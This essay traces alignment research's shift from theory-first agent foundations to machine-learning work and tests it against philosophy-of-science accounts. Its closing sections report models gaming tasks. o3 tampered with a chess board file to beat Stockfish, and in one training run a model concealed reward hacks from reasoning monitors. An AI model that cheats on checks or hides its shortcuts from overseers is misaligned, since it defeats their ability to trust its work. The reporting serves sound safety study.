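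### Ngo's partial shift

Richard Ngo gives the earliest date. In *What just happened?* he writes that alignment began a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic, experimental work around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy entered the field, about 2015. A paradigm is the set of problems and methods that researchers in a field share. He counts *Concrete Problems* as one early step in the shift.

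Ngo calls the shift partial because he thinks Christiano, whose writings did the most to persuade people, never found a stable research strategy. Ngo thinks each of the two objections Christiano answered in 2016 gave somebody a reason to build powerful AI. People at OpenAI justified larger language models as realistic systems to study, and Ngo believes MIRI was trying to build a different kind of AI itself.

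Christiano seems to have wanted a path between the two. But he joined OpenAI and worked on the same projects as colleagues who wanted larger models. His forecasts about AI had been good, and people took that as support for the company's strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there. He concludes that people came to accept almost any argument that building AI systems or working with AI companies was a safety strategy.

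So "partial" is mainly Ngo's judgment of how good the new approach is, and someone who disagrees could drop the word and still accept the date.

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, and he now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He was also interested in conceptual questions while at OpenAI, when Filan (2022) interviewed him about his analysis of the risks and his debates with Yudkowsky in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his series, quotes him as calling the push to engage with machine learning on its own terms a "significant mistake", and he includes himself in this criticism, having taken part in the push.

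Ngo saw the years after 2018 first-hand, but in 2015 he had not yet joined either company. His account of the beginning therefore relies mostly on what people published, a limitation he acknowledges. He follows Christiano because Christiano wrote so much in public. Amodei was one of the main people behind the new approach but published little about his views at the time, and Ngo believes that Carl Shulman, another early thinker on AI risk, had similar ideas and also kept quiet about them. If many people were persuaded in private conversations, the change could have started before it showed up in published work.

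### Krueger's slow growth and sudden surge

David Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, largely because he feared that AI would cause human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026) recalls that almost everyone he talked to about this risk mocked him at first.

He describes 2016 as the start of a more respectful period. *Concrete Problems* appeared, and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. Strangers at conferences stopped laughing when he told them what he worked on, but they showed little interest and went back to talking about their own research. In the second instalment of *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that the next big change was technological, not cultural, and came with large language models.

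Krueger remembers pragmatic safety research growing slowly for a few years and then surging in popularity from 2020. He thinks it surged because getting models like GPT-3 to do what they were capable of had commercial value. Neither curiosity nor fear of extinction had persuaded most AI researchers to work on alignment. The lack of curiosity surprises him, because the subject is full of the new, basic questions that scientists usually enjoy. For a while, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had that conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended.

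Krueger also describes a separate change that began in 2021 and grew stronger in 2022. Professors and other experienced researchers began telling him they were seriously worried about extinction and asking what they should do. Much of this happened before ChatGPT's release. If Krueger is right, some of the scientists who spoke publicly in 2023 had been worried for a year or more, and ChatGPT may have made it easier for them to say so.

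But Krueger did not hear from a random sample. Worried colleagues had good reason to approach someone known for arguing about extinction, and more of them would have done so as he became better known. He became a professor shortly after the surge he remembers, and *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* describes him at Cambridge with seven doctoral students. A new professor in the subject would meet many more people who wanted to work on it, even if the total number of such people had not changed.

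Records from the time fit a slower rise in interest than Krueger describes. In March 2021, Cotra was still asking whether aligning language models was a good idea, and the steepest rise in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers came only between 2023 and 2024. Krueger may have noticed interest before it produced papers, or he may be describing a change that took several years as if it took one.

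Krueger is also describing a much larger group than the safety field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted roughly 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, and the essay counted about seven people on its team for aligning more capable systems. Many of the researchers he saw taking up alignment after 2020 wanted better language models and would not have been counted among the 300.

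Krueger has a mixed opinion of the change. He helped write the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling, and says he insisted on including the point that such methods do little to establish that a system can be trusted. He later initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The podcast For Humanity interviewed him about Evitable, the non-profit he founded, and lists his scepticism about alignment research among the topics. As a campaigner, he has some reason to tell a story in which experts steadily come round to his view, though his account includes several moments when he thought they had and was disappointed.

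### A field that searches where the light is

John Wentworth, a theorist, writes in *Why Agent Foundations?* that his main question is how abstraction works. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a shared paradigm and then progress much faster, but in December 2024 he declared that hope basically dead. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that they work on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

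His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on the problem in Christiano's camera example, which is how to extract the information a model has when its sensors may be showing a fake scene. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate between AIs and gets small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

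To see how this could change a field, suppose that 100 people join it every year, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Suppose also that 30% of the people on hard problems stay each year, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. By the fourth year, the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 32%, although their number has risen from 50 to 71. A process like this needs no new model or influential paper to start it, and it has no obvious date.

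Wentworth adds that companies also select ideas. A chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI will prefer a safety expert whose views can be stretched to permit racing over one whose views forbid it. He also blames recruitment. In recent years, he writes, most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. He thinks most of these students lack the technical background to make progress on the hard problems, which he says requires roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate.

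In the postmortem, Wentworth explains why easy problems dominate. He says he takes their dominance as given, and he links to other posts for the argument. One later reviewer objected that the field was growing every year, agent foundations included, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth criticised was people sensibly choosing problems they could solve. Another reviewer found his points about recruitment and avoidance insightful. Even an organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly.

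His split between hard and easy problems also differs from the split between theory-first and machine-learning research. Alice's problem is about training neural networks, so she was already doing prosaic alignment when she gave up. The postmortem is better evidence about which machine-learning problems researchers chose in the 2020s than about when they turned to machine learning.

A theorist whom MIRI once supported suggests that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Wentworth leaves out this cause, which would put some of the damage to theory in 2020 or later. That damage would be to morale, though, and the agent-foundations papers that Silva and Oduro counted did not become rarer.

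### People who welcomed the turn

One commenter told Wentworth that he had the history backwards. The commenter thought agent foundations was ungrounded theory and that the field's greatest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Early arguments about AI risk relied on loose analogies with evolution and on simplified agents, some with unlimited computing power. By the mid-2010s, neural networks were succeeding at many tasks, and they did not fit those assumptions. For example, people can inspect and alter a network, and its behaviour does not reduce to decision theory.

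The commenter thinks many researchers kept to theory because it is fun and experiments are tedious. Abstract arguments had also convinced many of them that AI was dangerous, so giving up those arguments might have meant admitting that they had wasted years of work. The commenter also admits taking too long to abandon agent foundations. On this account, researchers had reason to turn to machine learning from the mid-2010s, but many did so only years later.

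Another reader wondered whether the two were discussing the same subject, since "alignment" can mean either stopping a chatbot from insulting its users or keeping control of a machine that can outwit everyone. Experiments could have come at the right time for the first problem and still have contributed little to the second.

Some researchers in companies and public bodies are encouraged by the results so far. Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI in 2020, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an assessment he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He would probably trust the considered wishes of one of these models, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person, but he remains very worried about future systems. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough.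 David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

None of the three gives a date for the turn. Hubinger's confidence in present methods comes from language models, so it is evidence that the later move to language models produced something useful, but only weak evidence about whether people were right to leave theory in 2016.

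### What was MIRI planning in 2016?

Wei Dai questioned the idea that all these accounts start from, that MIRI was doing pure theory. In a comment on the first post in Ngo's series, he wrote that MIRI had long planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and potentially a single philosopher. He argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that attempt.

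Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, that he remembered no clear retraction until much later, and that Jessica Taylor had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards human-level AI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was giving up the plan's most ambitious version, an AI that would act on humanity's ideal values, in favour of one that would carry out a single decisive task.

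Ngo suspected Dai of overstating the point, though *What just happened?* refers readers to Dai's comment when it describes MIRI as trying to build its own AI. Ngo also thought a great merit of the plan was that any failure would be harmless. MIRI meant to solve agent foundations first, and if it could not, it would never reach the dangerous stage. Another commenter doubted that MIRI still had such hopes in 2016, because Yudkowsky has said "I did my crying in 2015".

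Dai also has a personal interest in this account, since he opposed MIRI's plan when most people on the forum supported it. His evidence for 2016 is thin, consisting of an old plan, the lack of a retraction and his memory of a later conversation. MIRI's own documents are stronger evidence for the following years. They show that MIRI began hiring engineers in 2017 and that the project it abandoned in 2020 was a search for a new way to build AI.

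If Dai is right, MIRI had always planned to build something after working on the theory, and those engineers were the next stage of that plan. Its hiring in 2017 would then be poor evidence that machine learning had led it to give up theory for experiments.

### How far to trust the dates

Ngo and Krueger each found a mistake in their own memories. While writing, Ngo was horrified to discover that he had once voted strongly against a forum post that criticised the relationship between alignment researchers and AI companies. He thinks he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. Krueger's first instalment implied that Stuart Russell began to warn about AI after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but the second instalment dates the start of Russell's warnings to a conference panel in 2013.

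An email that Krueger kept is more reliable than either man's recollections. In early 2015 he told his research group that the study of advanced AI's risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", more than a year before he now remembers it starting to become respectable. The email fits his admission that he has felt several times that the subject was going mainstream, and it is a reason not to date the change by any one of those feelings.

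Hindsight also affects which events people remember. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) marked the tenth anniversary of Christiano's post by calling it and *Concrete Problems* foundational texts. They became foundational because of what other people did later. Neither Ngo's nor Krueger's account of 2016 mentions the machine-learning agenda that MIRI announced a month before *Concrete Problems*.

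| Who | Opinion of the turn | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | It helped companies build dangerous AI | Began around 2015 |
| Krueger | It brought attention but little assurance of safety | Slow growth from 2016, surge from 2020 |
| Wentworth | It rewarded easy problems | Over several years, with no single date |
| Wentworth's critic | It was right and came too late | Justified by the mid-2010s, often delayed |
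| Morgan S | It began with two classic texts | 2016 |

People tend to date the turn from whatever they think caused it. Ngo holds alignment researchers responsible for speeding up AI, so he dates it from when they chose a new direction. Krueger thinks commercial usefulness won over his colleagues, so he dates the surge from GPT-3. An early date also helps Ngo's argument, because researchers who changed course before the products existed cannot blame them for the change.

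However, their opinions of the change do not determine when they date it. Ngo and Wentworth both dislike the outcome, yet only Ngo names a beginning. Wentworth's critic disagrees with Ngo about almost everything else, but both trace the reasons for the change to the mid-2010s. Krueger, who was at a university rather than a company or MIRI, also remembers 2016 as a new era. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single account, but it would be stronger still if these people had not been reading the same papers and often the same forum.

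None of the researchers dates the start from ChatGPT. Their largest remaining disagreement is over 2020, which Krueger treats as a turning point and Ngo treats as one stage in a shift that had already begun. They were watching different people. Ngo follows a small group at OpenAI and DeepMind who had begun training models from human feedback years earlier, while Krueger describes academics who had ignored alignment until language models made it useful to them.

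## Was it a revolution or a gradual shift?

Ngo's phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the history of science, where people have argued since the 1960s about whether research fields change suddenly or gradually. Four accounts from that debate lead to different predictions about alignment research, which can be tested against the record since 2014.

### Four accounts of how a science changes

Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm starts from an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, impressive enough to win researchers away from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. They then do "normal science", working on puzzles with shared methods and rarely arguing about fundamentals. When too many puzzles stay unsolved, the field enters a crisis. Kuhn thought that researchers then produce so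 many versions of the old paradigm that its rules loosen, which allows a new paradigm to emerge.

Kuhn compared the choice between competing paradigms to a political revolution, because the procedures of normal science cannot settle it. Even after the choice is made, people who follow different paradigms talk slightly at cross-purposes. If alignment research changed in this way, theory-first work should have been in visible trouble before the turn, most theorists should have converted or dropped out within a few years, and the two camps should have struggled to understand each other.

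Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described a slower contest between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a belt of assumptions they can adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. A programme is progressive while its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and it degenerates when its members only explain away failures. Rival programmes can compete for decades, and a losing one can recover. On this account, theory-first and machine-learning research should have existed side by side for years while one gained on the other.

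The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in *Science and Values* (1984) that Kuhn treats a field's aims, methods and theories as a package that scientists accept or reject whole. Laudan thought scientists could change one of the three at a time and use the other two to justify the change. A historian who compares only the beginning and end of such a series will see a revolution, even though the changes were gradual. If alignment research changed this way, there would be no single year in which everything changed.

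In *Image and Logic* (1997), a study of particle detectors, the historian of physics Peter Galison found that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate traditions, and that a break in one seldom coincides with a break in the others. These staggered breaks make the field stronger, as staggered joints do a brick wall. Galison also described "trading zones", where groups with different ideas cooperate through a simplified common language. His account would lead us to expect that alignment's theories, its experimental methods and the AI systems it experiments on changed at different times.

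| Account | What the record should show | Date it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Theory in crisis, then a rapid change of allegiance | 2020 or 2022 |
| Lakatos | Two programmes competing for years | 2016, when a rival programme began |
| Laudan | Aims, methods and beliefs changing separately | No single date |
| Galison | Theory, experiment and instruments changing separately | A different date for each |

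### Does the date settle the question?

Whether the turn looks gradual or abrupt seems to depend on the date chosen for it. If it came in 2016 or 2017, language models were new material for a programme already under way, since OpenAI researchers applied to GPT-2 the comparison method they had used on simulated robots. Lakatos would expect a research programme to grow this way. If the turn came in 2020 or 2022, it looks abrupt, because a field that had mostly discussed idealised agents and small games seems to have switched to language models within a few years of a product's release.

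But an early date does not make the change gradual. *Concrete Problems*, the preferences paper and the gridworlds all appeared within 17 months, which is fast for any science. Kuhn accepted in a 1969 postscript that a revolution might involve fewer than 25 people and go unnoticed by everyone else. Some of the people involved in 2017 had changed their methods. At least four of the eight people who wrote the gridworlds paper (Jan Leike, Shane Legg, Tom Everitt and Laurent Orseau) had earlier published mathematics about idealised agents. They then began to run experiments but kept many of their earlier questions, such as when an agent will resist interruption.

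Even if the turn came as late as ChatGPT, it could still have been gradual. Publications grew fastest after 2022, but that doesn't establish when the growth began or whether anyone had changed their mind. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, argues that most paradigm shifts come from attempts at small improvements that happen to uncover something deeper, and that they can't occur without earlier improvements. ChatGPT fits this description because its sudden success followed five years of work on learning from human feedback.

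Kuhn admitted that naming a long episode after Newton or Franklin gives it "a single and somewhat arbitrarily chosen name", and naming one after GPT-3 has the same drawback. For Kuhn, a change is revolutionary when the new way of working is incompatible with the old one, so speed is a poor test of his account. More useful questions are whether a crisis came first, what became of the older school, and whether everything changed together.

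There is little sign of a crisis before 2016. MIRI had published its agenda only two years earlier, and in 2017 it was pleased with its theoretical progress and better funded than ever. In 2020 it gave up its search for a new way to build AI, but not its work on agent foundations. That failure may have discouraged people from joining the theorists after 2020, but it came too late to explain why others had started experimenting.

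The older school did not disappear either. Its theorists kept publishing at a steady rate even as their share of safety papers collapsed. This differs from Kuhn's account, in which a defeated school fades as its members convert or are ignored. He cites Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe, who, according to Franklin, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect" apart from one pupil.

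This part of the record fits Lakatos's account, but his measure of success, confirmed predictions, is harder to apply. Prosaic alignment can claim some successful predictions. Christiano bet on known techniques, and in 2018 he argued that AI would approach and pass human ability gradually, over years, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a sudden leap. *What just happened?* judges that events have supported Christiano on both points, though Ngo is otherwise harshly critical of Christiano's strategy. However, both predictions were about the progress of AI, not about aligning it. Agent foundations made hardly any predictions about existing systems, so judging the two by confirmed predictions favors whichever side has systems to test.

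Laudan's question about what changed together gives the clearest result. The table is a simplification, because no year had only one aim or method.

| | MIRI in 2014 | Company teams in 2017 | Company teams in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Understand what an aligned agent would be before anyone builds one | Reproduce failures in working systems and fix them | The same, and make a product do what its users ask |
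| Method | Definitions, theorems and counterexamples | Experiments on agents in games and simulators | Human comparisons and tests of language models |
| Belief about advanced AI | Its design is unknown | It may come from known techniques | It may come from larger language models |

Beliefs, experiments and aims changed at different times. Beliefs began to change with Christiano's 2016 post, when he did not yet think researchers knew which experiments to run. The experiments followed in 2017, while the researchers running them still expected advanced AI to be an agent in an environment. The change in aims is harder to date. In 2015 Soares described MIRI's research as guided by the question of what people would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The aim of such research is to remove confusion, and researchers can pursue it without explaining how the answer will be used.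 *What just happened?* recalls that researchers increasingly justified projects by their likely effect on the future, particularly whether they would advance alignment more than they advanced AI. Ngo connects this with the growing influence of effective altruism, which has no obvious link to any model's release.

Laudan's account therefore fits better than Kuhn's, and Galison's helps to explain why 2020 still felt sudden to many people. GPT-3 was in effect a new instrument, which let researchers outside OpenAI study a system that attempted almost any task they described. The change looks like a break to anyone who dates it by its instruments, but the experimental method of comparing two outputs had existed since 2017, and agent foundations carried on much as before.

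### A field with no paradigm to overthrow

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it does not yet have shared problems and methods. If they are right, there was no paradigm to overthrow in 2016, 2020 or 2022, and the turn to machine learning could not have been a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

Kuhn's history supports this objection. He thought revolutions happened in mature sciences and described a different process for young ones, using early research on electricity as his main example. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some experimenters treated attraction and friction as basic and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others gave attraction and repulsion equal importance. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors,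 which explained conduction well, but they had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion.

Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Franklin's theory explained the jar so well that most of the next generation adopted the theory, even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Researchers could then stop arguing about first principles and concentrate on selected effects, using specially built equipment. One of the competing schools had won, but Kuhn does not call this a revolution because the field had no common paradigm before it.

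A language model trained on human feedback might be alignment's Leyden jar, because people who held one view of the problem built it and everyone else now has to respond to it. But Franklin's theory won because electricians agreed that the jar needed explaining and that he had largely explained it. Kuhn writes that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that the whole group has come to see as urgent, and alignment researchers have no such result. A polite and helpful chatbot impresses many people who train models, but it does not address Wentworth's main concern, whether anyone can control a system that understands the world better than they do.

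This disagreement is also harder to end than the one about electricity for a practical reason. Anyone studying electricity could touch a Leyden jar and feel the shock, but alignment researchers cannot yet test their methods on the far more capable systems that worry them most. They also disagree about how much present models reveal about those systems, so experiments can answer many questions about today's models without settling whether researchers are studying the right thing.

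The objection shows that the field as a whole did not undergo a revolution in Kuhn's strict sense, but it does not show that the change was gradual, since one school can defeat its rivals quickly. It also applies less well to MIRI, whose small staff had an agreed list of problems, standard methods and examples of good work, such as the analysis of the shutdown button. That is about as much as Kuhn asks of a paradigm in a small community. If most of the staff had switched to experiments, that would have counted as a small revolution, but the agent-foundations researchers kept their programme.

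Kuhn's usual signs of a first paradigm do little to show whether alignment has one now. Those signs are new specialist journals, new societies and a place in university teaching. Alignment has workshops, a forum and training programmes, but Kuhn made an exception for fields such as medicine and technology, which exist mainly to meet a need outside science. Alignment is such a field, so its institutions may have grown because companies and governments wanted safer AI, whether or not researchers agreed on how to produce it.

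Another answer to the objection is that alignment researchers could adopt a paradigm from a neighbouring field. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, divides the history of AI into four paradigms: expert systems built from hand-written rules, machine learning from selected features of data, deep learning from raw data, and general-purpose models. The last shift turned AI from a set of single-purpose applications into a technology that people could adapt to many jobs. On this view, alignment researchers joined the deep-learning paradigm around 2016 and followed it into the next one, so some of the abruptness of 2020 came from changes in AI rather than within alignment.

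This is plausible for language models but less convincing for 2016. The essay treats game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, as a separate line of work on search and well-specified problems. But MIRI gave AlphaGo as a reason for expecting human-level AI sooner, so the essay's sequence of paradigms leaves out an event that changed alignment researchers' plans. The essay also uses Kuhn loosely, since it allows an old paradigm to survive alongside the new one.

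### Whose concepts won?

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026), Ngo argues that language models have shown some of alignment researchers' basic concepts for describing AI to be better than those of machine-learning researchers. He calls each group's set of concepts its ontology, and thinks the mismatch between the two used to make it hard for alignment researchers to explain themselves to machine-learning researchers.

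His simplest example is giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language. In machine learning, designers were supposed to set an agent's goal by writing a reward function, so just telling the agent what to do seemed a confused idea. Another example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as that someone is training or testing it. Nothing in the standard description of an agent playing Atari corresponds to this. Language models can follow instructions and can often recognise a test, and machine-learning researchers now use both concepts. Ngo complains that the researchers have added these concepts without revising the rest of their ideas, and that most could not explain clearly why a model follows instructions.

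Ngo's impression is that Ilya Sutskever began to take situational awareness seriously after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk about it at OpenAI, and that this was a main reason Sutskever moved into alignment. Sutskever then worked on "weak-to-strong generalisation", which trains a stronger model on a weaker model's answers. Ngo thought this research was unpromising from the start because it stayed within the concepts of machine learning. He criticised it inside the company and regrets not doing so publicly.

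Ngo also thinks that alignment researchers damaged their own ideas by translating them. "Goal misgeneralisation" means that a system learns a goal that fits its training but turns out to be wrong elsewhere. The name suggests that there was a correct way to generalise and the system missed it. Ngo sees a deeper problem, which is that "correct generalisation" is not well defined. For example, MIRI's classifier was trained on pictures of tanks only on cloudy days, and nothing in those pictures determines what it should do with a tank in sunshine. He includes his own paper on the alignment problem in this criticism and now values it much less. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* also argues that the community traded clear thinking for conformity, and warns that it is making a similar trade in politics.

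Ngo concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at pushing people to be precise and to read the existing literature. He is also less sure about the work of Owain Evans, who studies how models use facts from their training that do not appear in the prompt. Evans described this in machine-learning terms as "out-of-context reasoning", which seems to have helped him and others run interesting experiments.

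A larger difficulty appears in a footnote, where Ngo writes that fine-tuning on instructions helped bridge the gap between the two communities, partly by introducing the persona, the character a model plays when it answers. He says this concept belongs to neither side, yet he lists the people who think in terms of personas among those producing the most important new ideas. By his own account, then, some of the most useful concepts arose from work with language models.

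The replies challenged him on several points. One commenter recalled that the weak-to-strong project had deliberately restated alignment in machine-learning terms so that more people could contribute. They agreed that this had not worked out, but dismissed work on personas as "unfalsifiable just so stories" and thought that even typical safety work at the companies did more good. Another guessed that the persona idea had guided Evans's research. According to that idea, a pretrained model holds many possible characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely, which would help explain why training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general.

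In a further reply, a commenter disputed Ngo's claim that current alignment research relies on vague concepts such as scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. The commenter had not seen researchers treat scheming as a yes-or-no matter, and thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until someone had a scientific theory of honesty. Ten years earlier, Christiano and MIRI had the same disagreement about whether to wait for clearer concepts before working on machine learning.

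Ngo is right that some alignment concepts describe language models well, but they did not all come from theory-first research. Corrigibility did, whereas "inner alignment" (whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded) and "mesa-optimiser" (a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal) became established in 2019, through theoretical work on trained networks by Evan Hubinger and others. This work was prosaic theory, which had already accepted the turn to machine learning.

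His example of instructions is also awkward for the theorists. In the shutdown-button paper, the programmers have to choose a payoff for shutting down because the agent responds only to its utility function. They cannot simply ask it in English to stop and not to manipulate them. An agent defined by a utility function cannot take a plain request any more than one defined by a reward function can, so language models surprised both communities.

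The exchange of concepts is a problem for Kuhn's account and fits Galison's much better. Machine learning supplied the methods and systems, while alignment supplied some of the vocabulary that people now use to describe what those systems do. Terms such as "reward hacking" let an engineer who wants a reliable product and a researcher who fears extinction work on the same experiment without agreeing about why it matters. Ngo complains that alignment researchers gave up too much for this common language.

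### The return of reinforcement learning

The contrast between reward functions and instructions did not stay as sharp as Ngo's history suggests. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Developers train such models with large-scale reinforcement learning.

The training is more like the Atari experiments than like InstructGPT, because the reward comes from a program, as it did from the game's score, and not from human comparisons. The language model, which is the policy, receives a task whose result the program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, usually many times. The program rewards the answers that pass, and training makes the reasoning that led to them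 more likely.

Developers still use human feedback. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists instructions with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use among the training data for a reasoning model, and describes additional reinforcement learning on problems that require many steps, including mathematical proofs. Because developers have combined the two approaches, the second change, from deep RL agents to language models, now looks less like a replacement than it did in 2022. Researchers who spent 2017 studying how an agent exploits its reward were working on a problem that later returned in a much more capable system.

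A simple calculation shows why it returned. Suppose a model is learning to write code that passes a set of tests. Its honest attempts pass 30% of the time. In 5% of attempts it uses a shortcut, such as recognising the tests and printing the expected results, and these attempts pass 90% of the time. If each round of training makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts triples every round, because shortcuts pass three times as often.

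| Round of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that use the shortcut | 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% | 81% |

Real training is less regular, and developers try to block shortcuts when they find them. But the model in the example doesn't need to want to cheat, and constant pressure produces what looks like a sudden change in its behaviour between rounds 1 and 3. Similarly, if one kind of work in a research field is easier to fund and publish, its share can rise steeply without any crisis or new idea at that moment.

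### Cheating with and without saying so

Experiments since 2025 have found this kind of behaviour in language models. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research told models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 never won by ordinary play. In 88% of its runs it tampered with the system, for example by editing the file that stored the board position. The earlier model o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

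The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one counts hacks and the other counts attempts. The test also gave the models an impossible task and access to the files, so a model might have taken "win" as permission to use any means available. Ward stresses that nothing malfunctioned and that the models pursued the objective they had been given. Nobody had pointed out the file to o3 in the chess test, whereas in the off-switch gridworld researchers placed a button on the board and trained an agent in that one game until it learned to press it.

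Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training also put pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure can lead a model to stop taking shortcuts or just to stop mentioning them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there would be 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46.

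| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On that assumption, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone who counted only words about hacking would have seen a 61% fall and might have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence. But this compares only two small runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

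Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's run is a reason to check such improvements by examining what models do as well as what they write, since a model that hides its shortcuts can look like one that has stopped taking them.

These experiments have also created new work for theorists. Apollo Research, a safety group, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper examines why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Because arguments about the pressures responsible have so far been mostly qualitative, it proposes a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures and tests the framework on several training set-ups.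 One of the co-authors, Buck Shlegeris, worked with Christiano and Amodei on the amplification proposal of 2018. Researchers are now developing a theory to explain how existing systems behave, whereas in MIRI's 2014 agenda theory had to come before there was any system to test it on.
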